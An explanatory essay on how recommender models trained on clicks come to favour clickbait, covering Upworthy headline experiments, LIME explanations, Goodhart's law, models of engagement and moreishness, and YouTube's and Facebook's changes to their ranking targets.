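# Proxy metrics that diverge from real goals: clickbait, data leakage and what explanations reveal

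## Proxy targets and why explanations were proposed as a check on them

A machine-learning model finds patterns in recorded examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. The people who build one usually want some result in the world, such as readers who are glad they read an article. Often nobody has recorded that result, the *true goal*, so they train the model on a recorded quantity that stands in for it, called a *proxy metric*. Online, the most familiar proxy metric is the click. When the proxy diverges from the goal, a model can keep improving at its assigned task while it serves readers worse, and the usual test scores will not show it. In 2016, three researchers at the University of Washington proposed checking for this by finding out which features of the input a model relies on and having a person who knows the field judge whether those are good reasons.

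### A news site that counts clicks

A news site's owners may want satisfied readers, but its logs don't measure satisfaction. They record impressions (one for each time the site showed someone a headline) and clicks. Clicks divided by impressions give the click-through rate, or CTR. The American publisher Upworthy worked much like this, and Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released its records in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The archive records 538,272,878 impressions and 8,182,674 clicks between January 2013 and April 2015, a CTR of about 1.5%.

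Those numbers come from A/B tests, in which a site shows different versions of something to randomly assigned groups of visitors and compares what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the versions. Upworthy ran 32,487 such tests on combinations of headline and image. Editors watched the impressions and clicks come in, stopped the test when they had seen enough, and picked one version for the whole site, though not always the one that had performed best.

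An early success by Upworthy's founders shows what this kind of selection rewards. They took a video with a plain caption, which gave only the speaker's name (Zach Wahls) and the topic (family), and retitled it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". *When curiosity gaps backfire*, a study of headline wording, reports that it drew 17 million views, but a view count doesn't measure whether viewers were pleased. Many people called Upworthy's headlines clickbait, meaning headlines that win clicks by withholding information or by promising more than the item delivers.

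Now suppose the site replaces its editors with a ranking model, which scores every article for each reader and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Engineers train it on past impressions. For each impression, the model receives features, such as the words of the headline and what the reader opened last week, and predicts the *target variable* (or label), which here is whether the reader clicked. The engineers keep part of the log out of training and measure how well the model predicts the clicks in that part, which is called its held-out accuracy. This check can detect a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it cannot detect a badly chosen label, because the held-out rows use the same label as the rest. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that collecting more data cannot repair a poor target variable either.

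The site is now relying on a chain of proxies, with held-out accuracy standing in for how the model will do with live readers and clicks standing in for satisfaction. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, describes accuracy on held-out interactions as the common proxy for whatever value a recommender creates. Any link in this chain can fail. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes an experiment at Google News in which better recommendations took clicks from other parts of the page, so total clicks on the site did not rise. Clicks are also weak evidence of satisfaction. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people reply to a post because it made them angry, click on an item to find out what it is, or watch videos out of temptation. The paper still counts such actions as some evidence of value,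 with an explicit "like" counting for more than a click.

The example is simplified, but large platforms have the same structure. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) wrote up a workshop with practitioners from seven of them in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They report that most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement, meaning any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a comment, a share or time spent. The core of the score is typically a weighted sum of these predictions. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, gives the aim as predicting what a user will find "most valuable and relevant". The predictions it lists include whether the user will scroll past a post, open it full screen, or follow a link off the site, and how long the user will then stay away. Another listed prediction,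 whether the user would press "Show more", is closer to a direct statement of what the user wants.

### Why makers settle for a proxy

Platforms can collect clicks easily, immediately and in large numbers. To measure satisfaction, they have to ask people, and they survey only a small fraction of users. They can train a second model to predict everyone else's answers, but one platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

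Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back or keep paying, is recorded, but only after a delay. *The Boston Globe* wanted to know which digital subscribers it should offer discounts to in order to earn the most over several years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) explains that a newspaper that waits for the answer learns nothing in the meantime, while one that optimises short-term revenue may be pursuing a goal poorly aligned with long-term revenue. The researchers used older records to learn how six months of payments and reading predict later revenue, then chose discounts based on those predictions. The resulting policy was statistically indistinguishable from one based on the actual long-term outcomes, and it beat a policy based on simple short-term proxies. A proxy can therefore work well, but the *Globe* could check this one only because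 it had long-term outcomes to compare it with.

There is also a statistical reason, which applies even when the true goal is visible by the end of a test. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes it from experience at Netflix: a subscription service can see who has stayed, but most changes to a product move retention so little that only a very large experiment can detect the effect. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

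$$n = \frac{2\omega\,(z + 0.84)^2}{\tau^2}$$

where τ is the size of the effect, ω is how much the outcome varies from person to person, z sets how strict the test is, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of catching a real effect. The effect enters as a square, so an effect ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many people. To put illustrative numbers on it, take z = 1.645, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. A headline that lifts CTR from 1.5% to 2.2% needs fewer than 5,000 readers per version. (Upworthy's versions averaged about 3,600.) A ranking change that lifts monthly renewals from 95% to 95.1% needs nearly 600,000 per group. Tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, and few companies can put that many people into each of them.

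Chou recommends basing decisions on a weighted average of the proxy and the true goal, with more weight on the goal as experiments get larger. This is sensible when the goal can be observed, but it does not remove a trade-off between sensitivity and accuracy. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that, in practice, proxies that were more sensitive in the short term, and so more tempting to use, tracked long-term movement in the goal less well.

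Data scientists' working habits also favor proxy targets. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target variable. They mostly made do with data that already existed. They weighed a target's validity (whether it captures the concept they care about) against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it cost, and whether it would carry over to other places. They often compromised on validity. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used a score of 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to decide whether a project went ahead. This is probably because predictive performance, unlike validity, comes as a single number. Fifteen interviews outside the media business cannot establish how news sites behave, but these habits would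 favor a target like clicks.

### Explanations for developers and for users

An explanation, in the technical sense, is an account of which parts of the input moved a model's output, and by how much. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each input feature a signed weight for a single prediction. For example, a recommended article might get a large positive weight for the words "you won't believe" and a small negative one for its length. Developers are the main audience. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people, some thirty of them about explanations their organisations already used, and found that these mostly served engineers who were debugging their own models. The notes that platforms show to users are also called explanations, but they serve a different purpose. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this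 post?", which Sethuraman (2019) announced for the company in *Why Am I Seeing This?*, mentions things like a friendship, a group membership or the user's past interactions, and offers controls alongside. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, according to a contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). Users can adjust their feeds with the help of such notes, but the notes are poorly suited to discovering that a model has come to reward clickbait. The 2016 proposal concerns the kind of explanation developers use.

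### The argument of 2016

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this proposal in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, a method for producing feature attributions for any classifier. Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, and the paper lists ways in which this can mislead them. One is data leakage, where information about the answer is present in the training and test data but absent when the model is in use. The paper gives an example from earlier work by Kaufman and colleagues, in which the patient ID number in a medical dataset correlated heavily with the class the model had to predict. This would be very hard to notice from the raw data and the predictions, but an explanation would show "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction.

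The same passage also discusses recommendation, noting that the measures a developer can compute and optimise, such as accuracy, often differ from those the developer cares about, such as user engagement and retention. A practitioner may therefore reasonably prefer a less accurate recommender if the more accurate one gets its advantage from features of clickbait articles, which "may hurt user retention". Suppose that on the news site, model A predicts held-out clicks somewhat better than model B. Explanations of A's predictions repeatedly highlight teasing phrases, while explanations of B's highlight the article's subject and the reader's past interests. An editor who has read the explanations picks B despite its lower accuracy, and on this argument may well be right.

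The argument's premise that accuracy differs from the true goal is solid, and if anything the paper understates the difference. For a site that wants satisfied readers, engagement, the paper's own "metric of interest", is itself only a proxy, so a model could raise it and still leave readers dissatisfied.

The argument depends mostly on another premise, that people know things the metrics leave out. The paper grants that practitioners may be unable to measure retention, but holds that they still know something about how a model's behaviour affects it. Its authors' shorter article from the same year, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, credits people with intuition and business knowledge that evaluation metrics have trouble capturing. This is easy to accept for the patient ID, since nobody needs medical training to distrust an arbitrary number as a sign of disease. It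 is harder to accept for clickbait, because whether clickbait drives readers away is a factual question, and the paper says only that it may, without giving data. The explanation shows the weights, but a person has to judge them, so an editor who thought teasing headlines were harmless could look at the same list of features and launch model A.

To be usable, an explanation must also have weights that match what the model does and features that a person can recognise. A reviewer can easily spot a column named "Patient ID", but clickbait is a manner of writing, and a model might pick it up from many small cues, none of which looks suspicious alone. Nobody will read explanations for millions of predictions, so the paper adds a procedure for choosing a representative few to show the reviewer. To compare A with B, the reviewer needs explanations of the same form for both. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability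 of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives this as one reason to use methods that work without looking inside the model.

Even when all of this holds, an explanation may show that A relies on teasing phrases, but not how many points of accuracy the editor should give up to be rid of them. The clickbait recommender was also a thought experiment. The paper's own tests used text and image classifiers, and it mentions recommendation systems only as future work.

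Evidence has to settle whether models trained on clicks come to favour clickbait, and whether readers then leave. It also has to settle whether a leaked ID and a teasing headline are the same kind of fault, since the headline will still attract clicks after launch and the ID will be useless. Two further questions are how faithfully attributions reflect a model's workings and how often people who see them notice what is wrong. The hardest case for using explanations as a check is a model whose features all look reasonable, because the fault is in the label.

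## How a model trained on clicks learns to favour clickbait

A ranking model can learn to favour clickbait even when there are no mistakes in its data or training. If teasing headlines get more clicks than plain ones, the site's log records those extra clicks, and a model that learns accurately from that log will rank teasing headlines first.

### From the click log to the ranking

Each row of the log describes one impression and is labelled 1 if the reader clicked and 0 otherwise. A click gets the same label whether the reader loved the article or closed it in annoyance after three seconds.

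The simplest model that engineers would train on such rows is a logistic regression. It has a weight for every feature, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and converts the total into a probability. Take a single feature x, which is 1 if the headline withholds information and 0 if it doesn't. The predicted probability p of a click then satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + wx$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a click, b is a baseline and w is the weight. Training finds the b and w that minimise the average *log-loss*, a penalty of −ln p for each impression that led to a click and −ln(1 − p) for each that did not. For a prediction of 4%, the penalty is 3.22 if the reader clicks and 0.04 if the reader doesn't. The average penalty is smallest when the predicted probability equals the real click rate. In this model, w stops changing once the total predicted clicks on information-withholding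 headlines equal the clicks those headlines received.

Suppose the log contains equal numbers of plain and bait headlines. Plain headlines summarise the article, have a 4% CTR and satisfy 70% of the people who click. Bait headlines withhold the main fact, have a 6% CTR and satisfy 30% of the people who click.

| Per 1,000 showings | Plain | Bait |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 40 | 60 |
| Satisfied clicks | 28 | 18 |
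| Regretted clicks | 12 | 42 |

The best-fitting baseline is ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.18. The log-odds for bait headlines must be ln(0.06/0.94) = −2.75, so the weight on "withholds information" is the difference, about +0.43. If two articles are otherwise alike, the model therefore ranks the one with the bait headline higher.

The model correctly predicts that readers click 4% of the time on plain headlines and 6% of the time on bait. Adding the bait feature slightly improves the average log-loss on held-out data, from 0.1985 to 0.1975. If the engineers had a record of satisfied clicks and trained the same code on the same headlines with that as the label, the feature's weight would change from positive to negative, about −0.45, because only 1.8% of bait showings end in a satisfied click, against 2.8% of plain ones.

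The example holds for a range of click rates. A ranking by clicks puts bait first once its CTR passes 4%. If bait still satisfies 30% of those who click, however, it needs a CTR above 9.3% to produce more satisfied clicks than plain headlines. The ranking is therefore wrong whenever bait's CTR is between 4% and 9.3%.

### The log that the ranking produces

Once the model is live, its ranking determines what goes into the next log. Suppose clickbait's share of showings rises from 50% to 90%. Clicks per 1,000 showings rise from 50 to 58, which looks like a 16% improvement, but satisfied clicks fall from 23 to 19 and regretted ones rise from 27 to 39. The engineers then retrain the model on the new log. Some sites repeat this cycle very quickly. *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System* (Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, 2025) describes the feed of the Czech company Seznam.cz, where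 a model that predicts both clicks and time spent is retrained every five minutes.

In the simple example, the weight on bait does not grow with each round, although Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, call the process a "vicious spiral". As long as readers respond as before, the new log gives the same click rates of 4% and 6% and the same weight of +0.43. It contains fewer plain headlines, however, so the estimate for them gets noisier.

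Whether the model's preference for clickbait grows depends on details such as how engineers record non-clicks. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues paired each click with a random item that the user had never interacted with, instead of one that the user had seen and ignored. With such training data, an item that the site shows more often collects more positive examples whatever its click rate, so more exposure leads to still more exposure. But if readers tire of clickbait, its click rate drops and the model gives it less weight. This correction comes late, because clickbait keeps its place until its click rate has fallen to that of plain headlines.

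### Goodhart's law

This kind of failure is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people call by this name.

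*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the metric. A site that picks the headline with the best CTR in a small test selects partly for appeal and partly for luck, so the winner will usually be less appealing than its score suggests. This happens with any inexact metric. In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Among headlines that editors wrote before anyone ranked by clicks, a high CTR may well have indicated a good story, but that tells us little about the most-clicked headline out of 100,000.

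In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the metric without affecting the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which doesn't add to what they have learned. Rewriting the headline of an unchanged article is fairly similar. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, such as a publisher who learns what ranks well.

In the worked example, ranking by clicks makes readers worse off from the start because the part of the click count that doesn't reflect satisfaction is negatively correlated with it. Noise alone couldn't cause this, because if the proxy differed from the goal only by noise, choosing high-scoring items would still improve the goal on average, though by less than you would expect from the scores.

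### When selecting on a proxy lowers the goal

Every click in the example is either satisfied or regretted, so the proxy P (clicks) is the sum of the goal V (satisfied clicks) and an error E (regretted clicks). If V and E are jointly normal, meaning that they follow bell curves and any link between them is linear, the average V among items with a given proxy score p is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P=p] = \mu_V + \frac{\operatorname{var} V + \operatorname{cov}}{\operatorname{var} V + \operatorname{var} E + 2\operatorname{cov}}\,(p-\mu_P)$$

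where μ stands for an average and cov is the covariance of V and E. The fraction is the slope. It is the covariance of V with P divided by the variance of P, the usual formula for a regression line. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same coefficient for the average of V among all items above a high cut-off.

The denominator is the variance of P and can't be negative, so the slope has the same sign as the numerator. The slope is negative when cov < −var V. This requires the error to vary more than the goal and their correlation to be below −(standard deviation of V)/(standard deviation of E). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, in which case selecting on the proxy always helps.

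Take a site whose headlines average 23 satisfied and 27 regretted clicks per 1,000 showings, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. If the two are unrelated, the slope is 25/125 = 0.2. The top 1% of headlines by clicks then average about 80 clicks, of which 29 are satisfied, so ranking by clicks has worked tolerably well. Now let the correlation be −0.8, which makes the covariance −40. The slope becomes

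$$\frac{25-40}{25+100-80} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

and the top 1% average about 68 clicks, of which only 17 are satisfied. The site would have done better by choosing headlines at random.

A correlation of −0.8 is probably too strong for a whole catalogue of articles, because a popular subject attracts more clicks of both kinds, which pushes the covariance up. The condition is easier to meet when a site chooses between several headlines for the same article, or between similar articles that differ mainly in how much they tease.

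Assuming a bell curve is also optimistic. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error, or how often very large errors occur. When the tail is long, the items at the very top are mostly there because of a huge error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the metric further is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a strong case, in which a long-tailed error tends to be large where the goal is small, and the average value of the selected items falls towards zero as the cut-off rises.

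### What the Upworthy trials measured

The worked example assumes that wording alone can win clicks. Upworthy's tests are good evidence for this because they compared headlines for the same story. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023) credits Upworthy and its contemporaries with finding, through experiments, the style that people later labelled clickbait. In effect, Upworthy's editors used clicks to learn which wording to favour, as the model does in training.

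Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 variants and 5.7 million clicks. They dropped trials with only one headline, leaving 12,448, and used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline. For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the CTR by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, even though Upworthy had billed itself as a positive news outlet.

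These are relative changes. The average CTR was 1.39%, so one negative word raises it to about 1.42%, or one extra click in roughly 3,000 impressions. This effect is far smaller than bait's 50% advantage in the worked example, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of impressions can still pick it up, and a headline can combine many such cues. In one trial, four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons had CTRs from 0.66% to 1.10%. Some of that gap will be luck, because headlines in these trials averaged only about 3,800 impressions, and at that number the gap is only about 17 clicks.

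A headline can be negative without being clickbait. "Factory fire kills twelve", for example, withholds nothing, and plenty of clickbait is cheerful. Robertson and colleagues also state that they make no claim about how readers felt, so their trials support the premise that wording affects clicks but do not test the premise about satisfaction.

*When curiosity gaps backfire* gets closer to clickbait by measuring how concrete a headline is. Its analysis of 8,977 Upworthy experiments found that making a headline more concrete can raise or lower its click rate, which peaks at a moderate level of concreteness. The single positive weight in the worked example is therefore too simple, because a headline can be too vague to attract clicks. A more flexible model trained on the same log would learn how vague a headline should be to get the most clicks, but the log has no data on whether readers were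 glad to have read the article.

Another team compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and found that "I", "he", "she" and "they" raised the click rate while "we" lowered it, according to the summary by Matias (2024). Headlines often use "he" or "she" without a name to withhold who the story is about. A model could therefore learn a good deal about clickbait from pronouns, which are unlikely to look suspicious in a list of features.

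Matias, Munger and colleagues reported in a correction to the archive that 7,004 of its tests, or 22%, may not have assigned visitors properly at random between June 2013 and January 2014. Matias thinks the most likely cause is a caching service that showed everyone the same version until the cache expired. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

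### Titles and covers that outweigh the content

Wang and colleagues studied the same problem in a recommender. They divide an item's features into *exposure features*, which a user sees before clicking, such as the title and cover image, and *content features*, which the user sees only afterwards. Only exposure features can directly cause a click. They argue that a model trained to predict clicks will therefore rely on titles and covers and neglect the content, even when it has good data about the content. Better features won't fix this as long as the model is trained to predict clicks.

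One remedy is to train on what people do after clicking, such as pressing "like", but this feedback is scarce. In the TikTok data that Wang and colleagues used, about 39% of clicks ended in a "like", which they defined as a thumbs-up, a favourite or watching to the end. On TikTok, a model trained only on those clicks did worse than one trained on all clicks, apparently because it had too few examples. Hiding titles and captions from the model also made it worse in most comparisons, because they help to predict what people will like.

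Their own correction keeps the exposure features but subtracts part of their influence. It trains two predictors on clicks together, one using the whole item and the other using only the exposure features. The ordinary score is the whole-item score multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how attractive the exposure features are. The method then estimates a counterfactual score, which is what the item would have scored if the model had only its exposure features to go on. It computes this by replacing the whole-item score in the multiplication with that user's average over all items, and then subtracts the result from the ordinary score.

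In an illustrative example, a solid article has a whole-item score of 1.2 and an exterior score of 0.5, while a bait article has 0.8 for both. Multiplying each pair gives ordinary scores of 0.60 and 0.64, so the bait article ranks higher. If the user's average is 0.5, the method subtracts 0.25 from the solid article's score and 0.40 from the bait article's. The corrected scores are 0.35 and 0.24, so the solid article now ranks higher. An attractive title still helps an item whose whole-item score is above the user's average, but by less than before.

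Wang and colleagues tested this on the TikTok data and on Adressa, a Norwegian news dataset, counting only clicks that ended in a "like" as successes. The share of those items that appeared in a user's top 20 recommendations rose from 6.35% to 6.83% on TikTok and from 16.12% to 17.12% on Adressa. The corrected model also recommended fewer of the Adressa articles that people often clicked on without a "like".

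The gains are modest, and the subtraction explains only part of them. A version with the two predictors but no subtraction reached 6.65% on TikTok and 16.98% on Adressa, more than half of the improvement in both cases. The measure of satisfaction is also weak. On Adressa, a "like" means only that the reader stayed for more than 30 seconds, and a TikTok viewer who gives no thumbs-up may still have liked the video.

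The evidence for this diagnosis is less direct than it looks. Wang and colleagues made fake items by giving real ones the exterior, including the title, of something that people often clicked and seldom liked. The ordinary model ranked the fakes not far below the originals, and the corrected model ranked them lower. A model that relied too heavily on titles might well behave like the ordinary one, because the borrowed titles were attractive, but so might a model that hardly used titles at all.

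Blahut and colleagues tested four corrections on live traffic at Seznam.cz, using a separate model that rates how clickbaity each title is. One resembles the method of Wang and colleagues: during training, the rating feeds into the prediction through a separate path, which the engineers set to zero when ranking. This cut showings of heavy clickbait by 12%, with 0.6% fewer clicks and 0.8% more time spent. A cruder approach, multiplying each article's score by a penalty that grows with its rating, cut showings of heavy clickbait by 78%, with 2.9% fewer clicks and 1.5% less time spent. The share of clicks after which the reader left at once fell by 3.3%. A third correction, which added the penalty to the training loss, reduced clicks by 14.7% but increased time spent on articles by 2.2%. Blahut and colleagues also found that some clickbait titles lead to articles that hold people's interest,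 so the 30% satisfaction rate in the worked example can't apply to all clickbait equally.

### When publishers respond to the ranking

Publishers watch which articles get shown and write accordingly, so the supply of articles changes in practice, although this section has so far treated it as fixed. The publishers' response is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models it as a game.

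Each creator makes one piece of content and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of gaming, g, which covers tricks such as clickbait. In the simplest version of the model, engagement is q + g, so the platform can't tell the two apart. Producing the content costs q + γg, where γ is less than 1, so raising engagement through gaming costs less than raising it through quality. A reader's benefit is q − g/t + α, where t is the reader's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of content made with no effort. Readers accept a piece only if the benefit is at least zero. The platform recommends the acceptable piece with the most engagement, and its creator receives a prize of 1.

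If all readers are alike, a creator who wants to win uses as much gaming as readers will tolerate and adds just enough quality to keep them from leaving. Content with more gaming therefore also has more quality. No creator can settle on a fixed amount, because a rival could do slightly more and win. In equilibrium, creators instead choose their level of effort at random, with probabilities that make each level win just often enough to cover its cost. With two creators, the probability that a rival uses no more than g of gaming equals the cost of making acceptable content with that much gaming.

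Setting t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1 in the model of Immorlica and colleagues gives these averages for what a reader receives:

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Gaming | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.003 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

When recommendations are random, creators have no reason to make any effort, and readers get plain content worth 1. Engagement ranking gives readers higher-quality content, but they gain almost nothing from it because creators add quality only to make up for their tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking does worse than random recommendation whenever readers are alike and α is positive.

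Making gaming harder doesn't fix this. Creators have to put more of their effort into tricks to reach the same engagement, and the average quality that readers consume falls, in the example from 0.67 when gaming takes no effort to 0.52 when γ = 0.1. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make gaming easier. But in this example readers get exactly zero benefit when gaming takes no effort, so the extra quality would do them no good.

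The comparison with random choice depends on assumptions that may not hold. If effortless content is worthless to readers (α of zero or less), engagement ranking and random choice both leave them with no benefit. When readers differ in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random choice. Readers in the model can also judge a piece before they consume it, but clickbait works because real readers can't. For platforms that rank by clicks, Immorlica and colleagues reinterpret the condition to mean that readers put up with a disappointing article but quit the platform once their benefit falls below zero.

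Immorlica and colleagues' data offer only light support for a link between gaming and quality. They use a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about tweets in their feeds, treating anger as gaming and favourites as quality. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier tended to have more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But favourites are a form of engagement, so the correlation may just show that anger attracts engagement.

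The model is more persuasive about a limit of A/B tests. For any fixed set of articles, ranking by engagement yields the most engagement. A test on a small share of readers will confirm this, because publishers don't rewrite their articles for a two-week experiment, but they do respond once the whole site ranks by engagement. Immorlica and colleagues show that if readers vary enough, ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality would have.

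## What happened when platforms ranked by clicks and then changed the target

YouTube and Facebook both rewarded clicks, saw clickbait spread, and then changed their ranking targets. YouTube switched to watch time in 2012. In 2014, Facebook began to count how long people spent on an article, and it changed its ranking again in 2016 and 2018. Most of the new targets still measured behaviour, so how well they could work depends on why people's behaviour differs from what they value.

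Clicks are a poor measure of what readers want, partly because readers have to click before they can see the article. Measuring what people do after the click doesn't fully solve the problem, because people also keep scrolling through things they can already see and would rather not be looking at.

### Why people stay longer than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

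In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and its preferences count in the model as the user's real ones. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v̄ to it on average, and viewing the item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Otherwise it gets nothing more from the session.

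A user who is done may still stay, because with probability p the latest item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.

A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives the expected session length T and the expected net utility S:

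$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If S would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app at all, so both quantities are zero.

To see what happens when a platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, take v̄ = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net utility |
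|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness increases, sessions get steadily longer while the user gets less and less out of them, until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

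Suppose the platform had instead found content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93. Sessions would again average 14 items, but the net utility would be 7 instead of 1. The platform observes only session length, so it can't tell which of the two changes it has made.

The items that are hardest to put down may also be better, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that v̄ rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 1.9 as p approaches 1. Utility then climbs from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions last 18 or 19 items. In this example, engagement is a good guide to utility only until p reaches 0.5.

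Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour, so their argument doesn't depend on greed. They also assume that users know how a visit will turn out on average, which seems optimistic. Someone who underestimates p would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off, and the platform wouldn't get even the late warning of a user quitting. Siding with the reflective self is also a value judgement, since a person may be right to enjoy an evening of silly videos.

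If the model is roughly right, measuring behaviour after the click will catch articles that disappoint people, but not articles that people find hard to stop reading and later regret.

### YouTube's move to watch time

YouTube explained its change in a blog post for video creators. It had designed its search results and suggestions to produce views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks. The post gives "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. The new system favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer spent watching YouTube, including time on whatever they watched next.

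According to the post, people clicked less and total viewing time rose immediately. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later account in which the company reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Both accounts are the company's own, but the rise in retention is stronger evidence than the rise in watch time. A system that optimises watch time should increase it, whereas people choose whether to come back.

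YouTube also argues in its post that if people watch more, they are happier with what they have found. The model of two selves gives reason to doubt this inference, because total viewing time is close to the model's T. A video with a misleading thumbnail does badly under the new measure because people leave, but a run of videos that viewers can't bring themselves to stop watching does very well.

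Ranking by watch time also favours longer videos. Suppose one video shows how to fix a dripping tap in three minutes, and another takes twelve because it saves the answer for the end. If half the viewers of the second video leave after two minutes and the rest finish it, it averages seven minutes of watch time, more than the first video's full length. Counting watch time across the whole session reduces this bias, because someone who gets the answer in three minutes may go on to watch something else.

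Creators soon tried to exploit the new measure. Some told YouTube they had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others said they had lengthened theirs to increase total viewing time. The company replied that neither approach would reliably work and advised them to make videos that people want to watch.

### Facebook's successive fixes

Facebook had the same problem with links to articles. Posts that attracted many clicks reached more people and appeared higher in their feeds. El-Arini and Tang announced two changes in *News Feed FYI* in 2014. The ranking would take into account how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link, on the theory that someone who came straight back hadn't found anything worthwhile. It would also compare the number of clicks with the number of likes, comments and shares, because a link that many people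 open but few respond to has probably disappointed them. In an initial survey, 80% of the time people had preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

Both signals could mislead. A reader may be away for a long time because an article is absorbing, or because the publisher has spread it over a slideshow of slow pages. A reader who comes straight back may have quickly found the football score they wanted. The second signal is unreliable because people may read an article about a disease with great interest but not want to "like" it where their friends can see, and because an infuriating article gets plenty of comments.

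Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix reported in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that the change had helped, but that publishers were still relying on clickbait and users were still complaining about it. Facebook then targeted the wording of headlines directly. Its staff classified tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait by considering whether each one withheld information needed to understand what the article was about and whether it exaggerated in a way that created misleading expectations. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" withholds information, and "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates.

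A system learned from these examples which phrases are common in clickbait headlines but not in others, much as an email spam filter does. Facebook then moved links lower in the feed if they came from pages or websites that consistently used such headlines. A page that stopped posting clickbait would no longer lose reach.

In 2014 Facebook inferred satisfaction from readers' behaviour, whereas its 2016 system ignored that behaviour and applied a definition written by people. An article therefore couldn't avoid a penalty by holding readers' attention. But the system also didn't measure whether readers liked an article, so it penalised teasing headlines even on excellent stories. It recognised only the phrases in its examples, and publishers could invent new ones. Facebook used it to correct a ranking that still depended on predicted engagement.

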